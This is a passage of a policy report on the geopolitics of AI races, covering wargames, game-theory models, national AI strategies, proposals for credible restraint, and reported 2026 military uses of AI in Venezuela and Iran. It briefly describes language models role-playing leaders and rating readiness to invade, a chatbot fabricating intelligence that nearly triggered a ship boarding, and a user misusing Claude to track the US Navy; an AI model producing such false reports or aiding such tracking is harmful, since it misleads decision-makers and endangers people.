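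The losing side often used military action to stop the winner from deploying its system. Teams sometimes used force earlier too, mostly over Taiwan. Stealing a rival's model or research secrets was among the most common moves. Teams often reached transformative AI at about the same time, so many games ended with several winners.

In these games, the attacker was usually the side that was behind, whereas Burdette and Demelash think the leader is more likely to attack. The game format probably explains part of the difference. A team that is about to lose has little to gain by restraint, because play will soon stop and nobody has to live with the consequences. A real government that lost the AI race would still have cities to protect. But players do experience how it feels to watch a rival pull ahead, which is easy to miss in a written analysis.

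The evidence is also weak. An independent specialist interviewed the game's three senior facilitators, so the results are their impressions rather than a count of how many games ended in fighting. The facilitators designed the game partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, and it assumes a race from the start.

After four years, Gruetzemacher and colleagues worried more about a direct military conflict over AI. They had also come to think that a good outcome depends on an agreement that guarantees the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic governments. With such an agreement in place, they had grown more accepting of China winning the race. Players in their game seem to have feared being dominated by the winner more than coming second. If governments feel the same way, a leading state that wanted only prestige would have good reason to say so early and make it believable.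 However, teams in the game often deceived each other even after signing agreements.

### Game models of the race

A mathematical game models incentives and leaves out personalities. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two identical countries that each make a single choice, whether to develop AGI at a baseline pace or to accelerate by moving resources away from making it safe. Exactly one country gets AGI first and receives a benefit, A. The other adopts the technology later and receives a smaller benefit, B.

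If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss, c, because the AGI will be riskier.

Suppose A is 100, B is 20, x is 0.3 and c is 10. The table gives Arden's average result first and Brask's second.

| | Brask keeps to the baseline | Brask accelerates |
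|---|---|---|
| Arden keeps to the baseline | 60, 60 | 34, 66 |
| Arden accelerates | 66, 34 | 50, 50 |

If Brask is cautious, Arden gets 66 by accelerating and 60 by being cautious too. If Brask accelerates, Arden gets 50 by accelerating and 34 by being cautious, since it suffers the loss of 10 either way. Arden therefore accelerates whatever Brask does, and Brask reasons the same way. Each ends up with 50, when each would have had 60 if both had been cautious. This kind of game is called a prisoner's dilemma.

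The countries are in this trap whenever (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. The first bracket is the extra chance of winning that a country gains by accelerating alone, and the second is the difference in payoff between winning and losing. In the example, 0.2 × 80 = 16, which is greater than 10.

If the shared loss were 30, accelerating against a cautious Brask would bring Arden only 46, so both countries could safely stay at the baseline. But if Arden expected Brask to accelerate, it would still accelerate, because it would get 30 instead of 14. A shared danger therefore makes restraint possible but not certain, and each country also needs some way to check what the other is doing.

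The model covers the race, not what the winner does afterward. War appears only as part of c, which covers instability between great powers, accidents and misuse, so the model can't predict who would attack whom. The winner's expected conduct affects only B, which is high if Arden expects a victorious Brask to share the technology and leave Arden alone, and low if Arden expects to live under Brask's orders. With the other numbers as in the table, accelerating is always the better choice only while B is below 50. Governments may therefore race because they expect a winning rival to dominate them, and they might slow down if they were confident that it would settle for prestige.

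Abraham and colleagues also model a race with many rounds, in which AGI may arrive in any round and returns are smaller until it does. In their example, a country gains 6 by accelerating alone if AGI arrives. If the chance of arrival is 10% a round and countries choose one pace for the whole race, caution is stable only if it yields at least 0.67 more per round than accelerating alone. At a 50% chance, it must yield at least 6 more, so restraint is harder to maintain when AGI seems close. Countries can also threaten to race permanently if the other cheats, but this works only if they can detect the cheating.

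The model assumes that both countries know all the payoffs and value them equally, and that only one can win. Several of these assumptions are doubtful. Teams in Intelligence Rising often finished together, and Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a laggard might even benefit from the leader's work, as distillation already allows to some extent. That would weaken the reason to race.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) includes the use of force in its games. In the first game, the American and Chinese economies would grow fastest if the two countries cooperated, but they end up sabotaging each other. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, repeated rounds and the possibility of a preemptive strike, and each addition makes the competition less stable. Cooperation becomes possible only when he includes accumulating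 dangers that threaten both countries, such as misuse or loss of control.

Repeating the game can support restraint in the model by Abraham and colleagues but sharpens the rivalry in Root's, because the two models contain different moves and payoffs. A government therefore can't learn from game theory alone whether a long race is safer than a short one. The more dependable result is that fear of a shared catastrophe can make cooperation rational in both models.

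### Language models in the role of leaders

Some researchers have language models play a national leader, which lets them repeat a crisis thousands of times. Chupilkin (2025), in *The Prompt War*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o mini 640 short descriptions of a possible military intervention and ran each one 100 times. The model rated its readiness to invade from 0 to 100, with an average of 35. Strong support at home raised the score by about 26 points and a high chance of victory by about 23. Expected deaths, economic damage and foreign condemnation had smaller effects. A closing window of opportunity, which is important in theories of preventive war, rarely made a clear difference.

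When Chupilkin tried other models, average scores ranged from 2 for GPT-4o to 39 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was also less willing to invade when victory was likely. The results depend so heavily on the choice of model, even between two from the same company, that they can't show what a government would do. All the models he tested are now far out of date.

Newer models have played similar roles. Transcend (2026) describes an exercise at King's College London in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each led a nuclear-armed country through a Cold War-style standoff. Governments don't give language models that authority, and AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that people are still the greater danger. The simulations are more relevant to the RAND team's worry about hawkish advice. Officials who ask a model whether to intervene ought to know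 that one model may be far more likely to recommend war than another.

### Surveys and forecasts

Surveys of AI researchers are mostly useful for judging the assumptions behind these studies. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, who gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Expectations have since moved much earlier. More than half of those surveyed thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI reaching that level. This matters because Burdette and Demelash expect rapid change to increase the pressure for a preventive attack.

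Those figures concern the technology, not what a government would do with it. A direct forecast would have to specify the size of the lead, the attacker, the target and what counts as an attack. Someone might reasonably think that either the United States or China is unlikely to attack the other's homeland, but much more likely to carry out cyber sabotage or strike a country without nuclear weapons. AI researchers would have no special advantage in answering such questions, because they know more about how quickly the technology may change than about how presidents and generals behave in a crisis.

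## What the United States, China and Russia say they want

The American, Chinese and Russian governments have published a good deal about what they hope to do with a lead in AI. Their texts are easiest to compare on four points: what kind of leadership the government wants, over whom, for what purpose, and how it would use force. None of the governments has announced that it would start a war because it was ahead in AI, but they differ in how openly they say they want superiority.

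### The United States

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens by claiming that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. It argues that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain economically and militarily. Most of the plan is about prosperity, with measures such as lighter regulation, power stations, chip factories and training for electricians. It also appeals to prestige by comparing the AI race to the space race, calling for American AI to be the world's "gold standard", and predicting a renaissance in which AI deciphers ancient scrolls and creates new kinds of art.

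The White House's AI plan devotes about one of its 23 pages to the armed forces. The White House wants them to adopt AI quickly so that the United States keeps its "global military preeminence". It recommends a proving ground for autonomous systems, and agreements that would give the Pentagon priority access to commercial computing power in a national emergency. These measures would prepare the country for a serious war, but the plan contains no argument for starting one. Abroad, the White House wants to sell American chips, models and software to every country willing to join an American "AI alliance", and to keep advanced chips from adversaries. Dominance here mostly means that other countries depend on American technology. The United States would gain that position through exports rather than war, though it could still exploit the dependence.

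The signatories also expect foreign adversaries to have the equivalent of America's most advanced models "in the near future". They evidently don't expect the American lead to last many years, and in the bargaining model a state has more reason to attack if its lead is brief than if it is permanent.

In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, sent his commanders a strategy with a very different tone. He told them that the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, must become an "AI-first" fighting force (Department of War, 2026). He uses the word "dominance" six times and "deterrence" once. He calls the competition an arms race and wants AI to make American forces more lethal. One of his seven priority projects would use AI agents at every stage from planning a campaign to striking a target. Another would turn intelligence into weapons "in hours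 not years". He wants the military to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release.

Some of the most alarming phrases are about bureaucracy. Hegseth puts the department on a "wartime footing" and tells officials to weigh risks as if the country were at war, but the obstacles he has in mind are slow contracts, data restrictions and certification. He sets up a board that can waive any requirement that isn't law. He also writes that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", apparently meaning AI that doesn't reliably do what its makers intend. In the public text, he names no enemy and no war the department wants to fight, though there is also a classified annex.

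In public, the department described its goal in terms of rank. Its press release, *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*, promises to make the United States the world's "undisputed AI-enabled fighting force". Hegseth gave a defensive reason in a speech in Texas, saying the country needed dominance so that no adversary could use AI to threaten it, according to *US Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure Military Dominance*. The Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* describes AI as essential to "reestablishing deterrence" and to dominance in air and space. These statements are consistent both with wanting superiority to prevent attacks and with wanting it to make demands.

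President Trump's statements are more about winning than about what the winner would do. Rendall and colleagues quote his 2026 slogan, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and his claim that the United States leads China and everyone else and will keep leading. The White House promised in *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2026) that the country would continue "to dominate globally".

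Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The administration now calls all AI "Super Intelligence", so the accord isn't only about AI far more capable than people. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Companies monitor their models for dangers such as help with biological weapons or unintended hacking, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor checks it again, and a board committee oversees all of this. The accord doesn't limit what the American government may do to other countries with the models.

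Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. He increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Such a legacy is a kind of prestige, but for a president rather than a country.

American officials sound friendlier abroad. At a summit in New Delhi in February, they offered allies "sovereign" AI built with American technology, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). But Trump's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the summit that the administration totally rejects global governance of AI, Common Dreams reported. Under that policy, other countries could buy American technology but would have no say in how the United States used its own.

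### China

The Chinese government set out its ambitions in July 2017, in the State Council's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. Like the American plan eight years later, it was mainly an economic programme with a military part. The government wanted China to match the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than a trillion yuan. The State Council called AI a new focus of international competition and wanted to use it for economic growth, public services and national security. It also told civilian and military researchers to share their advances, and expected AI to support command decisions, war-gaming and equipment.

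Chinese officers write much more directly about war. They describe warfare as moving from a mechanised stage, through an "informatised" one built on sensors and networks, to an "intelligentised" one built on AI. In an intelligentised war, software would combine reports from satellites, drones and ships to identify the few links that hold an enemy's forces together, such as a command post or a data connection. It would then direct strikes on those links before the enemy's commanders understood what was happening. Some writers also want to confuse or demoralise the commanders, which they call fighting in the cognitive domain.

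Elsa Kania's 2017 study *Battlefield Singularity* found that Chinese strategists expected combat to become too fast for humans to follow. General Liu Guozhi, then head of the military's science and technology commission, warned that those who do not disrupt will be disrupted. In 2018 Zeng Yi, an executive at the arms manufacturer Norinco, predicted that no people would fight on future battlefields.

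Much of this writing treats the United States as the stronger power and AI as a chance to overtake it by changing how wars are fought, rather than by matching its forces. Some of it reflects fear, including fear for China's nuclear forces. Armies study wars that their governments never fight, so these opinions are better evidence of how China would fight than of whether it would. In its 2019 defence white paper, the government promises never to seek hegemony and to attack only if another state attacks first, but it refuses to rule out force over Taiwan. China claims Taiwan as its own territory, so it could invade the island and still say it had kept its promise to other countries.

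President Xi Jinping mentioned none of this when he opened an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2026. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) argued that no country should develop AI alone, called for a strong United Nations role, and objected to putting one country's security above that of others. He promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars over five years, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. He also welcomed the opening of a new AI cooperation organisation in Shanghai.

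The Chinese military's English-language website carried Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026), a summary of Xi's remarks to foreign governments. The summary also leaves out military uses. But in October 2022 Xi told a Communist Party congress that the armed forces should speed up work on unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities.

Specialists read the Shanghai speech as a bid for influence. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Kendra Schaefer argues that popular, freely available Chinese models give China a rare opportunity to make other countries depend on its technology. Johanna Costigan thinks Xi was speaking to countries without leading AI companies, which is most of the world. She doubts that China would put its promises of diversity ahead of its political preferences, and can't imagine it supporting Taiwan's effort to build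 its own language model. *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation* (Vaid, 2026) also presents Xi's diplomacy as a challenge to American dominance.

Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear intent on racing to superintelligence. Xi's speech opposing control by a single country adds little support for that view, because a country in second place has a strong reason to oppose such control. It would be much better evidence if China were ahead.

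### Russia

Putin made his remark about the ruler of the world to students in Yaroslavl on 1 September 2017. He had just told them that AI brought colossal opportunities and threats that were hard to predict. He then said that nobody should gain a monopoly, and that if Russia became the leader it would share its knowledge with the whole world, as it does with nuclear technology. He also predicted that drones would fight future wars and that a side that lost its drones would have to surrender.

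In context, Vladimir Putin's 2017 remark that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world" was closer to a warning about someone else's monopoly, though it sounds like a plan for conquest when quoted alone. He also said that if Russia took the lead, it would share its AI knowledge as it shares nuclear technology. That comparison is only partly reassuring, since Russia sells reactors abroad and gains influence over the buyers but does not share its nuclear weapons.

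Putin's later statements are more defensive. In 2019 he repeated that a country with a monopoly on AI would rule the world, but the national strategy he approved that year was mostly about the economy and living standards. In 2023 he called foreign domination of AI in Russia unacceptable and dangerous, and complained that Western systems ignored Russian culture. In November 2025 he said that Russia could not let itself become critically dependent on foreign models. Russia is far behind the United States and China, so its government has more reason to worry about another country's lead than to plan for its own. Yet Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 without any lead in AI, which suggests that a country's AI strategy reveals little about its willingness to fight.

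| Text | Leadership sought | Over whom | Main purpose | Use of force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, Action Plan | Global dominance in AI | Adversaries, especially China | Prosperity, standards, military strength | Prepares for a major conflict |
| Department of War, AI strategy | Military dominance | Unnamed adversaries | Lethality and speed | Plans for fighting with AI, names no war |
| Accord on Super Intelligence | None | Nobody | Safer models | Not covered |
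| China's 2017 plan | The world's main centre of AI innovation | Other leading countries | Growth and national security | Supports command and equipment |
| Chinese military writing | Faster and better decisions in war | Mostly the United States | Victory | Describes how to disable an enemy's forces |
| Xi, Shanghai speech | Shared governance | Nobody, in his account | Shared prosperity and security | Not covered |
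| Putin, 2017 | Opposes a monopoly, offers to share | Nobody, in his account | Opportunity and protection | Predicts wars between drones |

Of the three countries, China has the widest gap between its diplomatic statements and its military doctrine. American officials say they want dominance in nearly every setting, so foreign governments hear much the same message as American commanders. That doesn't mean the United States is more aggressive, because the leading state can attract allies and investors by boasting, while a challenger that boasts may frighten the countries it wants as customers.

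### Why the words prove little

Scholars of strategy use the term "cheap talk" for statements that a speaker can make without giving anything up. Suppose Brask, the laggard in the invented pair of states, thinks there is a 50% chance that Arden's government is peaceful. A peaceful government would promise never to exploit its lead, but an aggressive one would make the same promise to keep Brask calm until it was ready. If both kinds of government were certain to make it, the promise would give Brask no new information, and Brask should still put the chance at 50%.

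Suppose Arden does something that a peaceful government would do nine times in ten and an aggressive one three times in ten. If Brask had put the chance that Arden is peaceful at 50%, it should now raise it to 75%. Such a step is a costly signal if aggressive governments take it less often because of what they would have to give up. In January 2022, Russian officials said they had no intention of attacking Ukraine, but they gave up almost nothing by saying so, and Russia invaded the following month.

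Belligerent words can be just as misleading, because a government is often speaking to its own citizens. The White House's *Lead the World in SI*, a page for voters, lists American leadership in AI under the heading "promises made, promises kept", beside investment figures and an AI contest for schoolchildren. Hegseth was writing to officials whose budgets and habits he wanted to change, and "dominance" is more rousing than a call for faster software approvals. Both he and Trump can benefit from using the word without a war.

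Hegseth's memorandum gave his department 180 days to put "any lawful use" clauses into its contracts for AI services. Because this could mean losing suppliers that refuse, the memorandum is better evidence than a slogan. But it is evidence of a wish to use AI quickly and without restrictions, not of a wish to attack. Private records would be more useful, as Kennedy's taped remarks about the moon programme were, but historians usually have to wait decades for them.

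Loose talk also affects how rivals prepare. Chinese planners can't be sure that American talk of "dominance" is just a slogan, so cautious ones will prepare for the possibility that it isn't. Americans who read Chinese articles on disabling enemy command networks have the same problem.

### What could make restraint believable

A leading state that didn't want to fight would therefore need to do more than say so. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers what the United States could do. It defines restraint as a strategy in which the United States doesn't threaten its adversaries' survival, even if it acquires AI that would make this easy. The aim is to make a preventive attack on the United States less likely. Restraint leaves the country free to lead in AI, whereas keeping rivals' AI roughly equal or not building superintelligence at all would stop a decisive advantage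 from arising.

How much reassurance a rival needs depends on what it already believes. Say Brask sees a 30% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that Arden would get one if so, and a 40% chance that Arden would then use it to destroy Brask's independence. Multiplied together, these give a 6% chance that Brask loses its independence this way. If Brask would attack at anything above 5%, Arden only has to lower the last estimate from 40% to 30%, which reduces the overall chance to 4.5%. But if Brask were certain that Arden was about to gain a decisive advantage, Arden would have to lower that estimate to 5% or less. Patell and Guest think restraint is feasible in the first case and very hard in the second. A rival that expects to catch up also needs reassurance only until it does.

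### Why a promise may not bind a stronger state

Most costly signals work badly when the state that sends them may soon be overwhelmingly strong. Suppose a state called Arden would get 200 from superintelligence if it lived in peace with another state, Brask. An aggressive Arden government could get 500 by subduing Brask, and any Arden government would get nothing if Brask attacked first.

Arden might try to prove its good faith by spending 150 on an expensive gesture. A peaceful government would still end up with 50 and an aggressive one with 350, so both would make the gesture if it kept Brask from attacking. If the gesture cost 250, only the aggressive government would find it worthwhile. Patell and Guest conclude that a state can't prove restraint through spending that is the same whatever it does later, because an aggressive state has more to gain by buying time.

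A penalty that applies only if Arden breaks its promise is more useful. The aggressive government gains 300 more from subduing Brask than from living in peace, so a penalty above 300 would deter it. The usual penalty is a damaged reputation, which is why governments make important promises in public. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries might no longer be able to punish the United States.

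Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. A penalty of 400 outweighs today's gain from conquest of 300, but it would hardly matter if AI raised that gain to 3,000. They also describe a type shift problem, in which a government's aims change. Elections bring in new leaders, and a president who had no wish to dominate anyone might reconsider once doing so became easy.

### The measures and their costs

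Patell and Guest suggest combining several measures, since none is likely to be enough on its own. They regard the last three in the table as speculative.

| Measure | How it might reassure a rival | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Regular diplomacy | Rivals can watch American aims over time, and each new government can renew the promise | Mostly cheap talk |
| Respect for other countries' sovereignty written into AI systems' instructions | The AI might refuse to help destroy another state's independence | Users can often get around such rules, and rivals can't easily check them |
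| Limits built into AI chips | Could block especially threatening capabilities | Years from ready, and ordinary research could still lead to weapons |
| More oversight by Congress | More people could object to a surprise attack | The president gives up some secrecy and freedom of action |
| Chips or other assets held abroad | The United States would lose them if it broke its promise | It might take them back by force |
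| Weapons that can only fire in defence | The United States couldn't use them to strike first | Software would have to judge who was the aggressor |
| Automatic destruction or locking of important American assets after a first strike | Would make attacking very expensive | Gives up some national sovereignty, and a false alarm could be disastrous |

The effect of the proposals on Congress would depend heavily on their wording. A 2014 bill would have required the president to consult Congress about combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An attack by autonomous systems that was over in a day might meet neither condition. For covert action, the president can already limit notice to eight members of Congress in extraordinary circumstances. The Trump administration also maintained that it didn't need Congress's approval to bomb Iran's nuclear sites in 2025.

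Holding assets abroad is the most concrete of the speculative ideas. The United States could keep many AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy them. In the example, losing chips worth 400 would leave the aggressive government with 100, which is less than the 200 it gets from peace. But if it had an even chance of recovering them by force, it would expect to lose only 200, and attacking would be worth 300. The host would therefore have to be ready to destroy the chips at once.

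American policy is moving away from some of these measures. Hegseth wants models free of any supplier's rules that might limit lawful military use, which could include a rule requiring models to respect other countries' sovereignty. The board he created could also waive internal rules on how the armed forces use AI, unless Congress wrote those rules into law.

### Objections to demonstrating restraint

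One objection is that the United States would be making a concession to its adversaries. Patell and Guest answer that the United States would benefit by avoiding a ruinous war, and that at times during the Cold War it designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning. Their answer is convincing only if a preventive attack is a real danger. Burdette and Demelash believe rivals are unlikely to attack anyway, in which case the more expensive measures would achieve little.

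Government restraint can still matter when companies build the most powerful AI, because the government can buy what they make. Rivals may also see little difference between the companies and the government. Chinese military researchers, for example, treated Google DeepMind's AlphaGo as part of American state power.

Verification is a more serious difficulty. China would have to believe that the American AI systems it knew about were safe and that there were no others. Proving this would require intrusive monitoring of data centres, from which inspectors could learn how to build better systems. An AI that refused to help subdue another country might still help build a successor that would agree to do so. Engineers could try to make the refusal permanent by having each system pass it on to the next. But they might then be unable to correct a system with other dangerous flaws, or to remove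 bad principles that someone had made permanent in the same way.

Some measures could also frighten the people they are meant to reassure. If Congress suddenly passed special rules for weapons designed by AI, Chinese officials might conclude that such weapons were close. Patell and Guest accept this risk, which is probably a reason to begin early, when new rules would look like ordinary caution.

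Their definition would also let a state use its AI lead to take a disputed island, extract trade concessions or bomb a weaker country, as long as it kept its promise not to threaten its main adversaries' survival. A promise to Beijing and Moscow would not protect countries without nuclear weapons.

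## What leading AI powers have done so far

In the first two months of 2026, the United States attacked two countries without nuclear weapons, Venezuela and Iran, and its forces reportedly used AI in both operations. It did not attack China or Russia, which have nuclear weapons. Earlier leaders in military technology behaved in much the same way, but this doesn't show that AI caused either attack. A government with an AI lead might fight when it otherwise wouldn't, lose less by fighting, or only change how its forces find and hit targets.

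### The raid on Venezuela

On 3 January American forces attacked Caracas, seized President Nicolás Maduro and flew him to New York to face drug-trafficking charges. Six weeks later The Wall Street Journal reported that the military had used Anthropic's Claude model in the operation, through software from Palantir. Méndez and Babu, writing for Reuters, could not verify the report or say what Claude had done. Anthropic declined to discuss any specific operation, according to Fox News' *AI tool Claude helped capture Venezuelan dictator Maduro in US military raid*. Claude may have helped plan the raid or only summarised documents.

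The United States' dispute with Maduro began before any of this software existed. The United States stopped recognising him as president in 2019, and American prosecutors charged him in 2020. After the raid, Trump also talked openly about sending American companies into Venezuela's oil industry.

The United States had done something similar without AI in December 1989, when it invaded Panama to capture its ruler, Manuel Noriega, who also faced American drug charges. About 27,000 American troops took part and 23 of them died, while no American died in Caracas. Better intelligence, aircraft and special forces probably explain much of the difference, and nobody can judge how much Claude contributed without knowing what it did.

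### The war with Iran

The evidence is much better for Iran, which the United States and Israel began bombing on 28 February. American forces used the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform with Claude built into it. The News' *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), a reprint of a Washington Post story, reports that the system used classified satellite and surveillance data to find and rank targets, and that it suggested hundreds of them with exact coordinates. The Decoder, citing The Guardian, adds that it also recommended weapons, taking into account stocks and past results against similar targets, and assessed the legal grounds for a strike.

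American forces hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said AI tools cut work that used to take hours or days to seconds, and that people always made the final decision on what to shoot. He put the total at more than 5,500 targets after about 12 days, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports 13,000 after a month.

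AI clearly changed the method, but it is less clear how much it added to the scale of the bombing, since the United States bombed Iraq very heavily in 1991 and 2003 without such software. After the first day, strikes in Iran hit an average of a little over 400 targets a day. If the software could produce targets in seconds, something else probably limited the pace, such as the number of aircraft and bombs or a shortage of targets worth hitting.

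The evidence that AI reduced American losses is thin. The claim in the title of Seck (2026), *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury*, comes from Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads the Air Force's special operations command and was praising a tool his own service had adopted. A war with few American deaths was also possible before AI, since NATO lost nobody in combat against Serbia in 1999. By the twelfth day of Epic Fury, at least seven American troops had died and about 140 had been wounded. But Iran was a far more dangerous opponent than Serbia, launching more than 2,000 drones and 500 ballistic missiles in the early days, so the comparison can't show that AI failed to save lives.

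### Why the United States attacked Iran

None of the official explanations for the war mentions AI. On the first day, Trump said the aim was to destroy Iran's missiles and navy (Reuters report, Ward 2026). Two days later, the White House (2026) told Congress in a report that Iran was still seeking nuclear weapons despite the strikes of June 2025, and that diplomacy had failed. Air University, the US Air Force's academic centre, published a similar list of goals.

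Michael Waltz, the American ambassador to the United Nations, gave the fullest account of the American case for war with Iran in *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (UN Security Council, 2026). He claimed self-defence and the defence of Israel, citing events as far back as the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran in 1979. He also wrote that Iran had greatly expanded its missile production since June 2025 to shield its attempt to rebuild its nuclear programme. This implies that an attack would be harder later, which is the reasoning behind preventive war, although Waltz presented the war as the latest stage of an existing conflict. A critique on the legal website Just Security calls it a war of choice and argues that the United States never showed that Iran had carried out the kind of armed attack that would justify self-defence.

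Governments write such letters to make a legal case, so they would probably leave out AI even if it had made the president more confident. The history is stronger evidence. The same two governments had bombed Iran over its nuclear programme eight months earlier. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and the earlier war had shown that Israel could control the air over much of the country. Those facts are enough to explain why an attack looked possible in 2026.

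The United States didn't attack North Korea, although the two countries have quarrelled for even longer and the American lead in AI is similar. North Korea's nuclear weapons are the obvious explanation, but its conventional forces and its alliance with China matter too.

AI may still have affected what American leaders expected from the war. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had mistaken the speed and scale of strikes for victory. In March Trump said there was practically nothing left to target. In late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few oil tankers that tried to pass through the Strait of Hormuz. It was now led by the son of the supreme leader killed on the first day of the war. Trump acknowledged that the war had probably contributed to his party's defeats in the midterm elections.

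Feldstein's account fits O'Hanlon's warning that new technology encourages hopes of an easy win. Software that ranks targets can show a president how many are left, but not whether the enemy will give up once they have all been hit. However, Feldstein was describing what leaders believed during the war. There is no public record of anyone telling Trump beforehand that AI would make it short, though unreleased records may exist. Even with complete records, historians could not test whether he would have given the order in February 2026 without Maven.

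The war also shows that a supplier's rules may do little to restrain a government. Anthropic's usage policies forbade using Claude to support violence or design weapons. In the days before the war, the Pentagon moved to cut ties with the company after a dispute over how the military could use Claude. It later labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. The military kept using Claude in Iran while it waited for a replacement.

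The United States also could not keep rivals from using its best-known AI products against it, despite its lead in AI. In September Anthropic said it had stopped someone linked to Iran from using Claude to track the US Navy. According to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, the user had gathered information from public sources, including transponder codes for ships and aircraft and details about American personnel. The user had also researched weaknesses in ships' satellite terminals. In November 2025 Anthropic had reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude to try to break into about thirty organisations.

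### The Chinese ship

During the Iran war, a chatbot's mistake nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship. In The Intercept article *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, Biddle (2026) argues that the technology industry worries about rogue AI but pays too little attention to dangers like this one. His account comes from a CNN report, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), which relied on four anonymous sources.

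In the spring, an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on a ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. The familiar format seems to have made the finding look like ordinary, checked analysis.

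People made all the decisions after that. Commanders planned to intercept the ship, military aircraft took off, and armed personnel prepared to board. Before they did, officials looked more closely at the intelligence, discovered the error and called off the operation. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. According to Feng (2026), in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, CNN also could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions, and US Central Command did not immediately answer questions from the news agency AFP, whose story The Straits Times published as *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

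One of CNN's sources said the false report "almost started a war". That is possible but probably too strong. In 1993 the United States accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces followed it for weeks, until inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found nothing. China was furious and demanded an apology, but it didn't get one and there was no fighting. An armed boarding at sea near an ongoing war would have been more dangerous than an agreed inspection, since the crew might have resisted or a Chinese warship might have intervened. Even so, a war would have required several more bad decisions, in Beijing as well as Washington.

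The *Yinhe* incident also shows that false intelligence about Chinese cargo doesn't require AI. With AI in 2026, one analyst could quickly produce a wrong answer and a professional-looking report on it, without the colleagues who might once have questioned it.

This was an accident, not an attempt to exploit the United States' lead over China in AI, and the officials called off the plan to board the ship once they knew the truth. But it is the only one of the three episodes with evidence that AI changed a decision about using force.

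Competition may have made the accident more likely. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, American officials argue that their country must not fall behind because it might one day have to fight China. Hegseth's January strategy gave three million military and civilian staff access to AI models, but CNN found that organisations used different tools and had no common standard for checking the output. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* similarly concludes from the war that analysts need to know when to question a machine's recommendation.

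China's public reaction was mild. Feng, writing in the state newspaper Global Times, quoted Chinese analysts who called for cooperation on AI safety. By then the incident was months old and nobody had boarded the ship, so China risked little by staying calm.

### Competing for influence

In their dealings with most countries, the United States and China have treated AI as something to sell, share or withhold. China's main project is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and it opened in Shanghai a year later, when Xi offered training and technology to developing countries. Hosting the organisation gives the Chinese government a say over who attends, what they discuss and which standards they consider first. Such influence is a benefit of status, and China can gain some of it while its models are still behind.

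The American counterpart is Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025. Its members promise to cooperate to secure supplies of what AI needs, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Japan, South Korea, Britain and Australia were among the first to sign, and India joined in February 2026. Pax Silica is a group of suppliers, and its members have no obligation to fight for one another. But it could widen the gap between the American and Chinese coalitions, which would make a major war less likely, according to Kim's findings. Pax Silica also gives the United States influence over countries whose factories it needs.

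The United States and China compete for influence, but they have sometimes supported each other's diplomacy on AI. In 2024 China backed a US-sponsored UN General Assembly resolution on safe AI, and a few months later the United States backed a Chinese one on helping poorer countries develop AI.

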